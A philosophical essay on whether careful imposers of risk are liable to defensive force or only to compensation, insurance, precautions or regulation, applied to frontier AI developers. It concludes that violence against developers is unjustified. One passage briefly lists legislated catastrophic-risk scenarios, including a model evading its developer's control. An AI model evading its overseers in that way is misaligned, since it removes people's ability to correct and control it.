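# What those who impose technological risk owe short of being exposed to defensive force, and what frontier AI developers could fairly be made to bear

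## Responsibility without fault and the burdens it might justify

Philosophers of self-defence ask when one person may harm another to save an innocent life, and what about the other person makes this permissible. Much of the recent debate centres on a case McMahan (2005) invented in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. A man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously loses control of it in freak circumstances, and it heads towards a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she destroys it, with him inside, using an explosive she happens to be carrying. McMahan holds that she may kill the driver, and that she would not wrong him, even though he meant no harm and was not careless.

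Many philosophers resist that verdict. The driver's responsibility might still justify a burden milder than death, such as a duty to pay for the harm, carry insurance, fund precautions or accept regulation. The question matters in practice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because their work exposes outsiders to risk even when they do it carefully.

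### Liability, desert and blame

McMahan uses the legal term "liable" in a moral sense. A person is liable to a cost when imposing it on him for a given purpose does not wrong him. The driver is liable to be killed to save the pedestrian, so if she can step aside, his liability gives nobody a reason to hurt him. By contrast, McMahan points out that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when everyone could survive. On his view, anyone who deserves a harm is liable to it, but people can be liable to many harms they do not deserve.

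McMahan (2011) returned to this in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, a reply to critics. Two of them, John Gardner and François Tanguay-Renaud, had explored the principle that one may intentionally harm only those who deserve it. McMahan replied that this principle seems to rule out much of the law of compensation. A court that orders someone to pay for an accident deliberately takes his money, and under strict liability it does so whether or not he took due care. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud answered that the payer's loss is only a side effect of compensating the victim. McMahan thought that reading "intentional" so narrowly would exempt most other harming from the principle too. He agreed that someone who owes a heavy sum after a moment's minor carelessness does not deserve the burden, but he held that deserved harm is "the business of criminal law, not the law of torts",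 under which injured people claim damages.

So we don't need to find a careful company guilty of anything before asking whether it should pay. Blame still affects how much it should pay. McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree, and the more culpable someone is for a threat, the more harm it is proportionate to inflict on him to stop it.

### What the driver did that the pedestrian did not

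On the moral responsibility account, which McMahan defends, a person becomes liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, with or without fault. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, sets three conditions for that responsibility: the agent is of sound mind, is in control of her actions and is aware of their likely consequences. In his example, a foreign dignitary sees what looks like a pistol in the hand of a guest reaching out to greet her. It is a hologram projected by someone else, but she has every reason to believe it is real and draws her gun. She is blameless but meets all three conditions, so she is liable on this account. A person whom a tornado hurls down a well towards someone at the bottom is not liable, because he has no control over what happens.

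The third condition is a poor fit for the driver, who was hardly aware that killing someone was a *likely* consequence of going out. Otsuka's later wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) quotes, requires only awareness that the activity is dangerous, which fits the driver better. Other writers require foreseeability instead.

The argument for this account is about fairness. Somebody is going to suffer, and the driver chose to drive a heavy car for his own ends, knowing there was a tiny chance he would lose control of it. Otsuka compares this to gambling. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who separated option luck (the outcome of a risk that one could have anticipated and declined) from brute luck (the outcome of any other risk). A person who loses his savings at roulette does not have the same claim to compensation as a person hit by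 a meteorite. Otsuka thinks the driver gambled his own immunity from harm and lost.

McMahan relies on the fact that the driver imposed a risk on the pedestrian and she imposed no comparable risk on him. He is not claiming that only the driver could have prevented the collision, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home. He concedes that the difference in imposed risk is of "comparatively slight moral significance", but it settles the matter because a death cannot be split between them. If the pedestrian could save herself by an act that left them both with survivable injuries, she might have to accept her share, and killing him instead might wrong him. His concession matters a great deal when the cost is money, which can be divided.

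Otsuka argues that the driver's choice matters at least somewhat. Suppose the driver has fallen out and only a small child remains in the runaway car. The pedestrian then seems to have less justification for throwing a grenade, and the obvious explanation is that the child did not choose to drive. This is fairly persuasive evidence that driver and passenger differ, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to justify killing the driver, and many critics of the account think it is not.

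### Permissible on the evidence, unjustified in fact

The account depends on the same drive being permissible in one sense and unjustified in another. An act is permissible on the evidence if it would be permissible assuming that what the agent had good reason to believe was true. Driving a sound car to the cinema easily meets this test. An act is objectively unjustified if it would have been impermissible for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts, including what was about to happen. If the driver had known that his car would swerve at the pedestrian, he would have been obliged not to drive it. The threat he poses to her is therefore objectively unjustified, although nobody could have expected him to know that the car would swerve.

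McMahan contrasts the driver with a bomber pilot in a just war who knows that destroying a military target will also kill some civilians across a border. The target is important enough to make those deaths proportionate, and the pilot's act would still be justified if all the facts were known. He infringes the civilians' rights, meaning that he acts against them with justification. McMahan concludes that the pilot is not liable, but thinks the civilians may still shoot back. The driver has no such justification, so he would violate the pedestrian's right.

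A good cause does not by itself put someone in the pilot's position. An ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident also poses an objectively unjustified threat, because reaching the accident is not important enough to justify knowingly running over a pedestrian. McMahan admits that people hesitate to call her liable, but he can find no principled place to draw a line between her, a parent taking a child to the doctor, and a philosopher driving to a talk. An AI developer that cites the medical research its models might speed up is somewhere on the same spectrum. By this reasoning, the hoped-for benefits would free it from liability to defensive force only if they would have justified knowingly causing that particular harm.

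### Which activities count as risky

Foreseeability is hard to define. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, compares the careful driver with a homeowner from a case by Judith Jarvis Thomson. The homeowner comes home at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. Tonight, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping the switch will cause a lightning flash in a nearby house and kill his neighbour. Defenders of the moral responsibility account say that the driver is responsible for the threat he poses and the homeowner is not. But if "foreseeable" means that the harm would come as no surprise, the careful driver could not foresee his accident either, and if it means that one could imagine the harm happening, the homeowner could foresee his too.

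A numerical cut-off may not settle whether an activity is risky. One such cut-off would count an activity as risky if an hour of it carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm to an innocent person. Burri considers an experienced owner walking a gentle dog. The owner has no data precise enough to tell whether her walk exceeds the cut-off. There may not even be a correct answer, because the rate of harm among such walkers in 2018 may differ from the rate between 2008 and 2018, and nothing makes either group the right one to count.

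Her own solution does not rely on numbers. An activity is *foreseeably risk-imposing* if and only if, on the evidence, it is permissible only when the agent abides by certain duties of care. Drivers must train, slow down in bad weather and stay sober, whereas flipping a light switch requires no such precautions. Because these duties exist, the driver can tell that he is doing something dangerous and that his care reduces the danger without removing it.

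Burri adds two limits. First, the risk must be foreseeable. If talking to people with bad breath turned out to cause lung cancer, past conversations would not count as foreseeably risk-imposing, because no reasonable person knew of any duty to guard against it. Second, the harm must come from a danger that the duties exist to control. If the ordinary sound of a passing car startles a heart patient on his porch and he has a heart attack, the motorist is no more responsible than the homeowner with the switch. Burri develops this definition for an account she ultimately rejects, because she thinks responsibility for permissible risk can justify liability only under demanding social conditions. The definition does not depend on whether she is right to reject the account, and it is useful for burdens other than force.

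### Four milder burdens

People can be liable to costs other than violence. On one view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people are liable to any cost they have no right against bearing, so a taxpayer is liable to pay tax without having forfeited anything. Whether the ground of the driver's liability also covers such costs is a separate question, but defenders of the account already lean towards payment. Otsuka cites Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own and may want to offer some kind of recompense. Otsuka moves from this case to defensive killing, but recompense seems the easier conclusion to accept. McMahan notes that a careful driver who merely injured the pedestrian would escape liability in tort. He believes the law would come closer to justice if it made the driver pay, though he leaves open whether the side effects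 of such a rule would be acceptable.

Compensation is one of four burdens that a careful risk-imposer might bear, and their differences affect what could justify each one.

| Burden | When it falls due | Who benefits | Must harm have occurred? | Can it be divided or returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | After the harm | The injured, or their survivors | Yes | Several parties can split it, and a court can order repayment after an error |
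| Insurance | Premiums before and during the activity | The injured, through payouts; the insured company, through protection from a ruinous bill | For a payout, yes; for a premium, no | Firms can pool the cost; premiums for past cover normally stay with the insurer |
| Precautions | Before and during the activity | Everyone exposed to the risk, most of whom nobody can name in advance | No | Others can contribute, but time and money already spent are gone |
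| Regulation | For as long as the activity continues | The public | No | An industry can share the cost; a legislature can repeal a rule but seldom refunds the cost of following it |

The answers in the third column, on whether harm must have occurred, make it hard to apply the driver's case directly to companies. McMahan considers a runaway car that threatens another motorist instead of a pedestrian. Both motorists took the same risk, but he holds that only the one whose car has gone out of control is liable, because liability to defensive killing requires causal responsibility for the threat. A premium, a safety test or a reporting duty also falls on careful companies whose products never hurt anyone, so justifying it takes more than showing that a company took a risk and harm resulted.

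### Frontier AI developers

In its analysis of the state bill SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described frontier developers as those who use an extraordinary amount of computing power to build the most powerful and expensive models. The law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), is decent evidence that their work meets Burri's test. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Future of Privacy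 Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the law sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents.

Burri's test concerns moral duties, and a statute cannot settle what is morally permissible. But the test requires only that it be indefensible to train such a model while taking no care over the dangers on that list, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend doing so.

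The weaker point is the content of the duties. Burri first describes them as "relatively well-defined", which is true of driving. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to define criteria for acceptable risk that have a meaningful connection to harm. Outsiders also struggle to check what care a company has taken, because many laboratories, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), disclose too little about their safety measures and testing. The vagueness of the duties probably does not take a developer out of Burri's category, since a developer can know that it has entered a dangerous line of work without knowing how much care is enough. But it does make "with due care" much harder to establish for a developer than for a motorist. Burri's second limit also still applies, so a developer would not be responsible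 for a kind of harm that no duty of care was meant to prevent.

The argument below assumes that developing frontier AI with due care can be permissible, as driving is. If it is not, a developer that goes ahead is at fault and cannot excuse itself by saying that its permissible alternatives were less rewarding. McMahan holds that culpability is a stronger ground even for defensive force than blameless responsibility is, and culpability would also make each of the four burdens easier to justify.

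## Why responsibility for permissible risk is a weak ground for violence

Defenders of the moral responsibility account think the careful driver's choice to take a small risk connects him closely enough to the death he threatens to make him liable to lethal force. Seth Lazar thinks this connection is too weak, and Jonathan Quong thinks it is the wrong kind. Both were writing about killing, and most of their arguments don't rule out a duty to pay money.

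### Lazar's objection

Lazar (2009), in *Responsibility, Risk, and Killing in Self-Defense*, attacks two arguments for the account. The Responsibility Argument is about who brought about the predicament. Applied to the driver, it runs roughly like this:

1. Either the driver or the pedestrian has to die.
2. The driver is responsible for the fact that one of them has to.
3. If a harm is bound to fall on someone, fairness puts it on whoever is responsible for the predicament.
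4. So the driver is liable to the harm.

The Risk Argument is about who endangered whom:

1. The driver knowingly and voluntarily exposed the pedestrian to a small risk of unjust harm.
2. Through bad luck, that risk is about to turn into harm.
3. Someone who exposes others to such a risk for his own ends should bear the cost if it goes wrong.
4. So the driver is liable to the harm.

Lazar holds that the Responsibility Argument collapses into the Risk Argument. The Responsibility Argument singles out the driver as responsible for the predicament, but the pedestrian could also foresee that a car might leave the road, and she went for a walk anyway. If going out despite a foreseeable danger makes him responsible, it seems to make her responsible too. In that case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, why shouldn't they toss a coin? McMahan answers that the driver endangered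 the pedestrian, not the other way around, but this answer just restates the Risk Argument.

So everything rests on the Risk Argument. But the right not to be killed is about as strong as rights get, and having taken a tiny, permissible risk is a weak reason for losing it. Lazar makes a related point about war in *Associative Duties And The Ethics Of Killing In War*. If minimal responsibility were enough, almost every adult in a modern state would be liable to be killed in wartime, because taxpayers and voters all contribute a little to the state's capacity to fight. Avoiding that result requires a "fit" between how responsible a person is and what happens to him.

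McMahan can repeat his point that a slight difference in responsibility is enough when a death can't be divided between the parties. This is a reasonable answer for one driver and one pedestrian, but it makes the driver's responsibility a tie-breaker, and liability normally does more than break ties. Suppose three careful drivers lose control at the same moment, and the pedestrian can survive only by killing all three. If each driver is liable, it is hard to explain why she may not kill them, yet a tie-breaker between two lives should not justify killing three people to save one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this kind of result hard to accept when the attackers are not fully culpable.

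Basing liability on responsibility for permissible risk also makes it depend on luck. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, a Justice Everywhere blog post about his own research, the philosopher Lars Christie considers people who behave identically, only one of whom ends up posing a threat, because of causes outside her control. He asks how it can be fair that she alone becomes liable to defensive harm. The standard answer is that they all gambled and she lost, but most people would think it monstrous to run a lottery in which the losers are killed for going to the cinema.

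The point about weight mostly doesn't carry over to money, because a slight responsibility can be matched with a small payment. Luck is also less of a problem. Careful drivers who all ran the same risk can't share a death, but they can pay into a common fund that spares the unlucky one most of the cost.

The point about the pedestrian's own responsibility carries over a little better. If she is as responsible as he is, perhaps she should pay half. But a frontier AI developer would find this argument difficult to make. A pedestrian can avoid busy roads, with some inconvenience, whereas hardly anyone can live beyond the reach of an engineered disease. And someone who is merely within its reach contributes very little to the predicament.

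Lazar's worry returns when the damages would be ruinous. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a similar argument in the book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation*. On this view, duties of repair should not be completely out of proportion to the wrong, and tort law's demands are reasonable only because insurance cushions them. A careful company facing damages many times its assets could fairly raise the same complaint. That is a reason to cap or spread the payment, but it doesn't show that the company owes nothing.

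### Quong's objection

Quong approaches the driver from another direction. In his book *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), he argues that people become liable by treating others as if they had fewer rights than they do. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, sets out this "moral status account" and then attacks it. In the terms used here, a person A is liable to defensive harm for an act when:

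- the act is permissible on the evidence only on the assumption that some other person, B, lacks a certain right;
- B in fact has that right, and so faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to her rights.

The account fits a case McMahan also uses. The authorities warn a householder that an escaped serial killer is nearby and will attack anyone he meets. The killer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, knocks on the door to ask for help, and the householder lunges at him with a knife. Quong stipulates that the householder reasonably believes the twin is the killer, so the householder is blameless. But the attack would be permissible only if the twin had lost his right not to be stabbed, and he has not. Quong therefore counts the householder as liable.

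On Quong's view, people have a right against an act only if they can reasonably demand that others refrain from it. They can't reasonably demand that everyone give up careful driving, because the risk of each trip is tiny and the practice benefits them all. So the pedestrian never had a right that the driver stay off the road, and he didn't treat her as having fewer rights than she has when he set out. She may still defend herself, because Quong thinks everyone may give some priority to their own life. But the driver keeps his right not to be killed and may fight back.

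Otsuka objects that if it is unreasonable to demand that people stop driving, it is surely also unreasonable to demand that the householder stand still in front of someone who looks exactly like a murderer. By Quong's own method, then, the twin never had a right against the attack, and the householder should escape liability along with the driver. Quong anticipates a similar objection. He says that reasonable demands determine which rights people start with, but people can lose those rights only through their own conduct, which gives them control over what they keep. Otsuka answers that people ultimately want control over their lives, and starting with fewer rights reduces that control too.

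This is a good argument for treating the two cases alike, but it doesn't establish whether both the driver and the householder are liable or neither is. Someone who feels sure that the driver is not liable can conclude that the householder isn't either.

Christie leans that way, because he thinks liability to defensive harm requires culpability. He tests Quong's account with a case in which Albert hates Betty. A runaway trolley seems about to kill five people, and Albert can divert it onto a side-track where Betty is trapped. He ignores the evidence that this would save the five and diverts it simply to kill her. In fact the five were never in danger. The evidence would have justified diverting the trolley as the lesser evil, and that justification doesn't assume that Betty lacked rights. So on Quong's account Albert is not liable, even though he is trying to murder Betty.

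Christie also objects to the comparison with gambling. Gamblers should bear their losses because they were free not to play, but people under attack can't refuse to defend themselves without risking terrible harm. That seems right about the householder. It helps the driver much less, or a company deciding whether to train another model, because both can choose not to go ahead without anybody attacking them.

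Helen Frowe criticizes Quong's claim about driving as a practice. Quong measures the risk by the particular journey, so a driver on an icy road can't appeal to the fact that most driving is safe. Yet he measures the benefit by the whole practice, so the benefits of buses and deliveries help justify a trip to the cinema. Frowe argues that a risk to others has to be justified by the good that the particular act might do. An afternoon's entertainment may well justify a minute risk, but the benefits of buses don't strengthen that justification.

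Frowe's other reply, which matters more for payment, separates a right that someone not take a risk from a right not to suffer the harm. Even if the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, she may still have a right that he not kill her or leave her with the costs of his trip. If a man's brakes fail through no fault of his own and he wrecks his neighbour's fence, he plausibly owes her the price of the repairs, even though driving benefits everyone. Frowe thinks the same reasoning allows force before the collision, but one can accept her verdict about the fence without accepting that.

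Another worry concerns mistakes about facts rather than rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Clark's objection that a person can intuitively become liable by wrongly believing that her act endangers no one. This is the mistake a careful AI developer is most likely to make. Its staff may understand that people have a right not to be poisoned but be wrong about whether their model could help a poisoner.

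Quong (2024) lists published replies to Otsuka, Frowe and Christie, so he has not conceded the dispute. But its outcome may not matter for compensation. Quong regards compensation, unlike defensive liability, as a matter of distributing costs fairly. He also accepts, in a passage Christie quotes, that people can owe damages for blameless acts. Christie agrees that the two kinds of liability differ. A person can pass a debt to an insurer, but the idea of insuring oneself against moral liability to defensive harm "makes little sense".

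So a driver could keep his right not to be killed and still have no right to leave the pedestrian with the hospital bill. Clark (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, between losing a right against harm and losing what usually comes with it, such as standing to complain or to claim compensation.

Quong's objection does weaken one argument for payment. If careful driving infringes nobody's rights, the driver's payment can't be repair for an infringed right and has to rest on a fair division of costs. Christie notes that countries differ widely in where they impose strict liability, and that nobody regards this as an affront to morality. He concludes that such liability is a matter of social agreement, not something morality settles by itself. But Frowe's fence example suggests that some duty to pay exists before any law does. Perhaps both are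 partly right, and morality requires that the victim not be left with the cost but allows a good deal of freedom over who pays and how.

### Does frontier AI development meet Quong's conditions?

Quong's defence of driving depends on three conditions. The risks must not fall disproportionately on some groups. The harms must be incidental, meaning nobody seeks them as an end or uses them as a means. And the risk must be acceptable given the benefits everyone gets from the practice.

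Frontier AI development most clearly meets the condition that any harm be incidental. A developer doesn't need anyone to be hurt for its model to work or sell. Some users may intend harm, but that isn't the developer's purpose.

The spread of risk is harder to judge. Most pedestrians also drive, take buses or order deliveries, whereas a handful of companies train frontier models and nearly everyone else is only exposed to the danger. But Quong's condition concerns where the risk falls, and a pandemic could affect almost everybody. Smaller disasters might harm people less evenly. Cyberattacks, for instance, could do the most damage where hospitals and water companies can't afford good security.

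The comparison with driving fails mainly on the condition about benefits. The danger of an ordinary trip can be estimated from a long record of accidents, and Quong argues that even people without cars benefit from driving roughly as much as drivers do. There is no comparable record for catastrophic harm from AI, nor a settled standard of acceptable risk. AI's benefits could eventually spread as widely as those of driving, but much of that is still a forecast.

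Frowe's complaint also has some force here. A company that weighs the medical promise of AI in general against the risk of one training run credits itself with the benefits of the whole practice. It should count only what the model from that run adds, which may be fairly little if a competitor already sells something similar.

Quong treats what he calls abnormally risky activities, such as keeping tigers, separately. He suggests that whether keeping a tiger is permissible could depend on having some arrangement, such as a tax, to compensate people injured by a careful owner's tiger. Frontier AI looks more like the tiger than the car. If so, even on the theory that seemed to offer developers their best defence, development may be permissible only with such an arrangement. And if the risk is unacceptable even with compensation, development is impermissible on the evidence, and developers lose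 the defence Quong gives the careful driver, since he counts a reckless driver as liable.

### Why the responsibility account does not license force against developers

Even if Lazar and Quong are both wrong, and a careful developer could in principle become liable to force as McMahan's driver does, it wouldn't follow that anyone may attack a developer.

Under this account, nobody is liable to force merely for taking a risk. A pedestrian may not shoot a driver for backing out of his garage, even though some drivers kill people. Training a model is like backing out of the garage, because nobody can yet point to a particular harm that will certainly happen unless someone stops the company.

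Uncertainty also makes violence worse. Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is objectively worse, other things equal, the greater the risk the killer took that the victim was innocent. Riskier killing shows more disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine the victim's security. A person who attacks an AI researcher on the basis of a contested forecast takes a very large risk that the researcher is innocent.

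Force also has to be necessary. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, while others hold that an attacker can be liable to it but that inflicting it would still be wrong. Unnecessary force is wrong on either view, and people worried about a developer can instead sue, complain to a regulator, publish evidence or campaign for legislation. California has already passed a law on frontier models.

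These routes are slow and may fail, which weakens them as alternatives because necessity depends partly on each option's chance of success. But violence must also have a decent chance of working, and a person who ignored the peaceful options while they were open has a weak case for saying that none remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonas Haeg's view that a defender's past choices count against him when the person he would harm is not culpable. A developer that takes due care is not culpable, so Haeg's view would apply to someone who attacked it.

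Violence would probably not avert the threat in any case. Destroying the car ends the danger to the pedestrian, but hurting an engineer or an executive leaves the company's other staff, its computers and its competitors in place. Some philosophers defend resistance that can't succeed, such as when a doomed man surrounded by killers shoots a few of them to assert his dignity. That defence requires that the killers are culpable and that the victim has no other way out, and neither condition holds here.

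The best case for the opposite view involves many small contributors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a villain holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, hoping for a $20 reward. A hundred litres would drown her, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems she may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. But those helpers are taking part in a murder that is already happening, and killing one of them would save her. If contributing a little to a possible future harm were enough to make someone liable, chip designers, investors and paying customers would be liable as well as researchers, which is the same absurdity that Lazar found in wartime.

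Proportionality also limits how much defensive harm may be inflicted on a developer. McMahan and Saba Bazargan think a careful developer's lack of fault lowers this limit, while Quong thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat. Any harm to bystanders, such as a cleaner or a visitor, needs a separate justification as the lesser evil, which requires preventing substantially greater harm than one causes.

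If high stakes made violence proportionate even when it had only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, they would license an attack on anyone whose work features in a sufficiently frightening forecast. That would include people trying to make AI safer, if someone believed their research was speeding up AI. Proportionality also depends on the chance that violence would make the catastrophe more likely, for instance by driving the work into secrecy. And even a proportionate harm can be unnecessary or useless.

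If developing frontier AI is impermissible even with due care, a developer that goes ahead may be liable to more harm. But even then, the threat would still be speculative rather than imminent, the courts would still be open, and a competitor could still carry on the work.

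## Whether liability to pay has the same limits as liability to force

Quong and Christie both hold that a person can owe money for a harm without having been liable to force. McMahan (2008) had drawn a similar distinction in *Justification and Liability in War*. He holds that a justification cancels liability, and Uwe Steinhoff had objected that people who justifiably harm others still seem to owe their victims compensation. McMahan replied that liability to pay afterwards does not imply liability to defensive force beforehand. In an example he took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a snowstorm breaks into an unoccupied cabin and burns some of the furniture to avoid freezing to death. The hiker infringes the owner's rights and owes him for the damage, but the owner would have had no right to keep him out by force.

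Something similar happened in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a Minnesota case from 1910. The Lake Erie Transportation Company tied its ship to Vincent's dock during a storm to protect the ship and its crew, and this damaged the dock. The company acted permissibly, and Vincent would have done wrong to stop it, but he sued and won $500.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, also uses a cabin case, in which an injured walker breaks in for bandages. It is a reply to people who think it unfair to make anyone pay for doing what morality allowed. Bazargan says that charging the walker may be unfair, but that leaving the owner to pay for the broken window would be more unfair. If so, an AI developer can't refuse to pay merely because it took due care. But the walker knew he was taking somebody's property, whereas a careful developer has only run a risk of harming people. The case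 therefore shows that a person can owe payment without being at fault, but not that running a risk with due care is enough to make someone owe it.

McMahan's separation of liability to pay from liability to force is useful to anyone who wants developers to pay but not to face violence. If the two are separate, the objections to force do not rule out payment, but someone still has to explain why a careful risk-imposer owes it.

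### Karhu's symmetry thesis

Karhu, in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, thinks McMahan is mistaken. He defends what he calls the substantive symmetry of compensation and self-defence, on which a person is liable to bear a cost in compensating for an injury if and only if he would have been liable to bear the same cost in defence against that injury. Suppose a victim may break one of an attacker's legs, but not both, to stop him breaking her wrist. If he does break her wrist, she can demand compensation that costs him as much as one broken leg would, but not as much as two.

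Karhu asks what would happen if the two limits differed. If victims could impose more harm in defence than they could later claim in compensation, people who can't defend themselves would lose out. A woman whose disability kept her from stopping an attack might get nothing, while someone without the disability could have protected herself completely. If victims could instead claim more later, a woman might be morally required to let an attacker injure her and then be allowed to collect a sum that hurt him more than her defence would have. She would even have a moral incentive to let him injure her.

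This is fairly persuasive as long as everyone knows what is about to happen. In practice, defenders usually have to guess, and they are not impartial. Bazargan cites David Rodin's point that this is a reason to prefer redress to force, since a court has time to find out who is liable and for how much. But that point concerns what people should do when they are unsure who is liable, so it doesn't refute Karhu's claim about who is liable.

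Karhu's next argument resembles the Responsibility Argument that Lazar attacks. It starts from a duty not to impose too much of the burden of one's choices on other people without their consent. Someone can impose a burden on his victim by injuring her, or by injuring her and then not compensating her, and Karhu doubts that this difference affects how large a burden is permissible.

Of Karhu's arguments, this one matters most for careful developers because it depends on responsibility, not malice. If Lazar is right that such responsibility counts for little, it counts for as little before the harm as after it, so his objection lowers both limits but preserves the symmetry between them.

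Karhu also suspects that people misclassify the cases. Self-defence usually *negates* a harm, meaning it aims to ensure that the victim never suffers it. Compensation usually *offsets* a harm, leaving the victim no worse off overall although she has still suffered it. Comparing the two therefore mixes a difference in timing with a difference in the kind of help. To separate these differences, Karhu imagines a victim who has already lost her left leg in an unrelated accident. An attacker is about to cut off her right leg, or has just done so. In each version she has one way of helping herself, and using it will cause the attacker the same amount of harm, H.

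| | Negating the harm | Offsetting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Self-defence: she stops him and keeps her right leg | Offsetting in advance: she can't stop him, but she regrows her left leg first |
| After the attack | Restoration: she has her severed right leg reattached | Compensation: she can't save the right leg, but she regrows the left one |

Karhu thinks the only real difference within each column is timing, and it is hard to believe that H could be proportionate one day and disproportionate the next. A victim whose leg is reattached still spends some time without it, and the attacker may owe her more for that, but this is because she has suffered a larger harm.

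Someone who can undo a harm normally has to undo it. A thief, for example, can't choose to keep the goods and send a cheque. But Karhu argues that the most a person can be made to bear is the same whether they undo the harm or compensate for it, so the limit is neither higher nor lower when the harm can't be undone.

Almost all of this concerns people who deliberately attack others, and a careful developer is very different from them. The points about timing probably still apply, because it would be strange if the amount a careful person is liable to bear, however small, increased sharply at the moment of impact.

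### Back to the cabin

The hiker looked like a counterexample because the owner could charge him for the damage but couldn't shut him out. Karhu replies that these burdens are very different, since damages cost the hiker the price of a door and some furniture, while exclusion would kill him. The true defensive counterpart of damages is payment upfront. Karhu imagines a mountain where all the hikers carry credit cards and a cabin owner fits a card machine to the door. In a blizzard, the machine charges hikers for the damage they are about to do. If the owner may bill them the next morning, it is hard to see what is wrong with billing them at the door.

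Likewise, the preventive counterpart of the $500 award in Vincent is doing $500 of damage to the ship, rather than casting it off, if that would somehow spare the dock and put nobody in more danger. Karhu also argues in the other direction that the after-the-fact counterpart of shutting the hiker out would be to stop somebody from saving the hiker's life in order to recover the price of the furniture, which nobody would allow either.

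This seems to me the right way to read these cases, or at least Karhu's opponents need to offer a better one. Bazargan reads the cabin case in much the same way, holding that the walker is liable to payment but not to force because he can pay without losing his life. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers* (2016), Steinhoff makes a related complaint by a different argument. He accuses McMahan of confusing whether someone is liable with whether others may interfere with what that person is doing, and of making a similar mistake about compensation.

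An AI developer cannot rule out liability for damage just by showing that the public has no right to stop its training run. Stopping the run and paying for a particular injury are burdens of very different sizes, so an argument against imposing the first does not settle whether the developer can be made to pay.

Karhu's argument for charging upfront assumes that the damage is certain, as it is with the hiker, who will burn the furniture. A developer training a model may never hurt anyone, so the card machine example does not by itself justify making every careful company pay in advance.

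### What follows for someone who took due care

If Karhu is right, liability to pay doesn't need a different basis from liability to force. The careful driver's responsibility may be much too slight to justify killing him but still enough to justify making him bear a loss equal to the value of his car, whether the pedestrian wrecks the car to save herself or a court orders him to pay that amount afterwards. Payment is easier to justify because money matters less than life and because several people can share the payment.

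If liability to pay and liability to force have the same limits, the driver can't owe damages and also be immune, as Quong thinks he is, to a defensive harm that would be no worse for him than paying. Anyone who thinks the driver both owes damages and has this immunity has to reject Karhu's thesis and find another reason for him to pay.

To test which side is more plausible, suppose the pedestrian is about to lose a leg and can save it by pressing a button that wrecks the driver's car without hurting him. She may surely press it. That alone doesn't show that the driver is liable, because she may also wreck a stranger's parked car if that is the only way to save her leg.

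Whether someone was liable to a harm affects what they are owed afterwards. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) describes a man who knocks over a bystander while rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice. He is justified, but he owes the bystander an apology or compensation. Nobody owes either to a villain whom a defender kills to save an innocent victim, because the villain was liable to be killed. By this test, the pedestrian would owe the stranger for the parked car, but it would be odd if she owed the driver for his. If she doesn't, he was liable to lose it, and by Karhu's thesis he would have been liable to pay as much if she had lost the leg instead. The test isn't conclusive, since someone who shares Quong's view of driving might prefer that they split the cost of the car. But it gives some reason to think that careful people can be liable to sizeable losses from defensive action,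 not only from court awards.

Equal limits on liability to pay and liability to force help less when the victim dies. The driver might have been liable to lose everything he owns to save her life, but once she is dead no payment can do her any good, and a person is liable to bear a loss only if it would achieve something. Paying her family compensates them for their own loss, which is a different and usually smaller injury. Equal limits therefore guarantee victims the least in the worst disasters an AI system could cause, those that kill people.

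Rodin finds a related difference between goods that money can replace and goods that it can't. If a faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to a neighbour's carpet, she may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If the chance is only 10 per cent, she may do less. But if someone is playing Russian roulette with an unwilling victim, it seems that a defender may kill the person playing even if only one chamber in ten is loaded. Liability to property damage varies by degree with facts such as the probability of harm, whereas liability to be killed can depend on whether a minimum threshold is crossed. This difference helps to explain why payment and force look so different in practice. It is no objection to Karhu, because the neighbour is also acting in defence, and the damage she may do varies by degree.

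### Steel's weaker claim

One can accept most of this without thinking the limits match exactly. Steel's *Defensive and Remedial Liability* defends the more modest view that the same, or very similar, considerations make people liable to defensive measures and to court-enforced remedies. The paper is about what may be taken from someone against his will, which is narrower than what he ought to pay. If a stranger generously lets you break his arm to save yourself from something worse, you may owe him money out of gratitude, but forcing you to pay would defeat the purpose of expressing it.

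The case for the view proceeds in small steps. You may grab a thief's arm as he reaches for your bag. If he takes it and runs, you may trip him to get it back. You hardly seem to need a new justification for this, since in both cases you may use force because the bag is yours. Compensation often prevents harm too. If someone shoots you in the leg and you will develop arthritis without expensive treatment, money for the treatment prevents a harm that the shot would otherwise cause.

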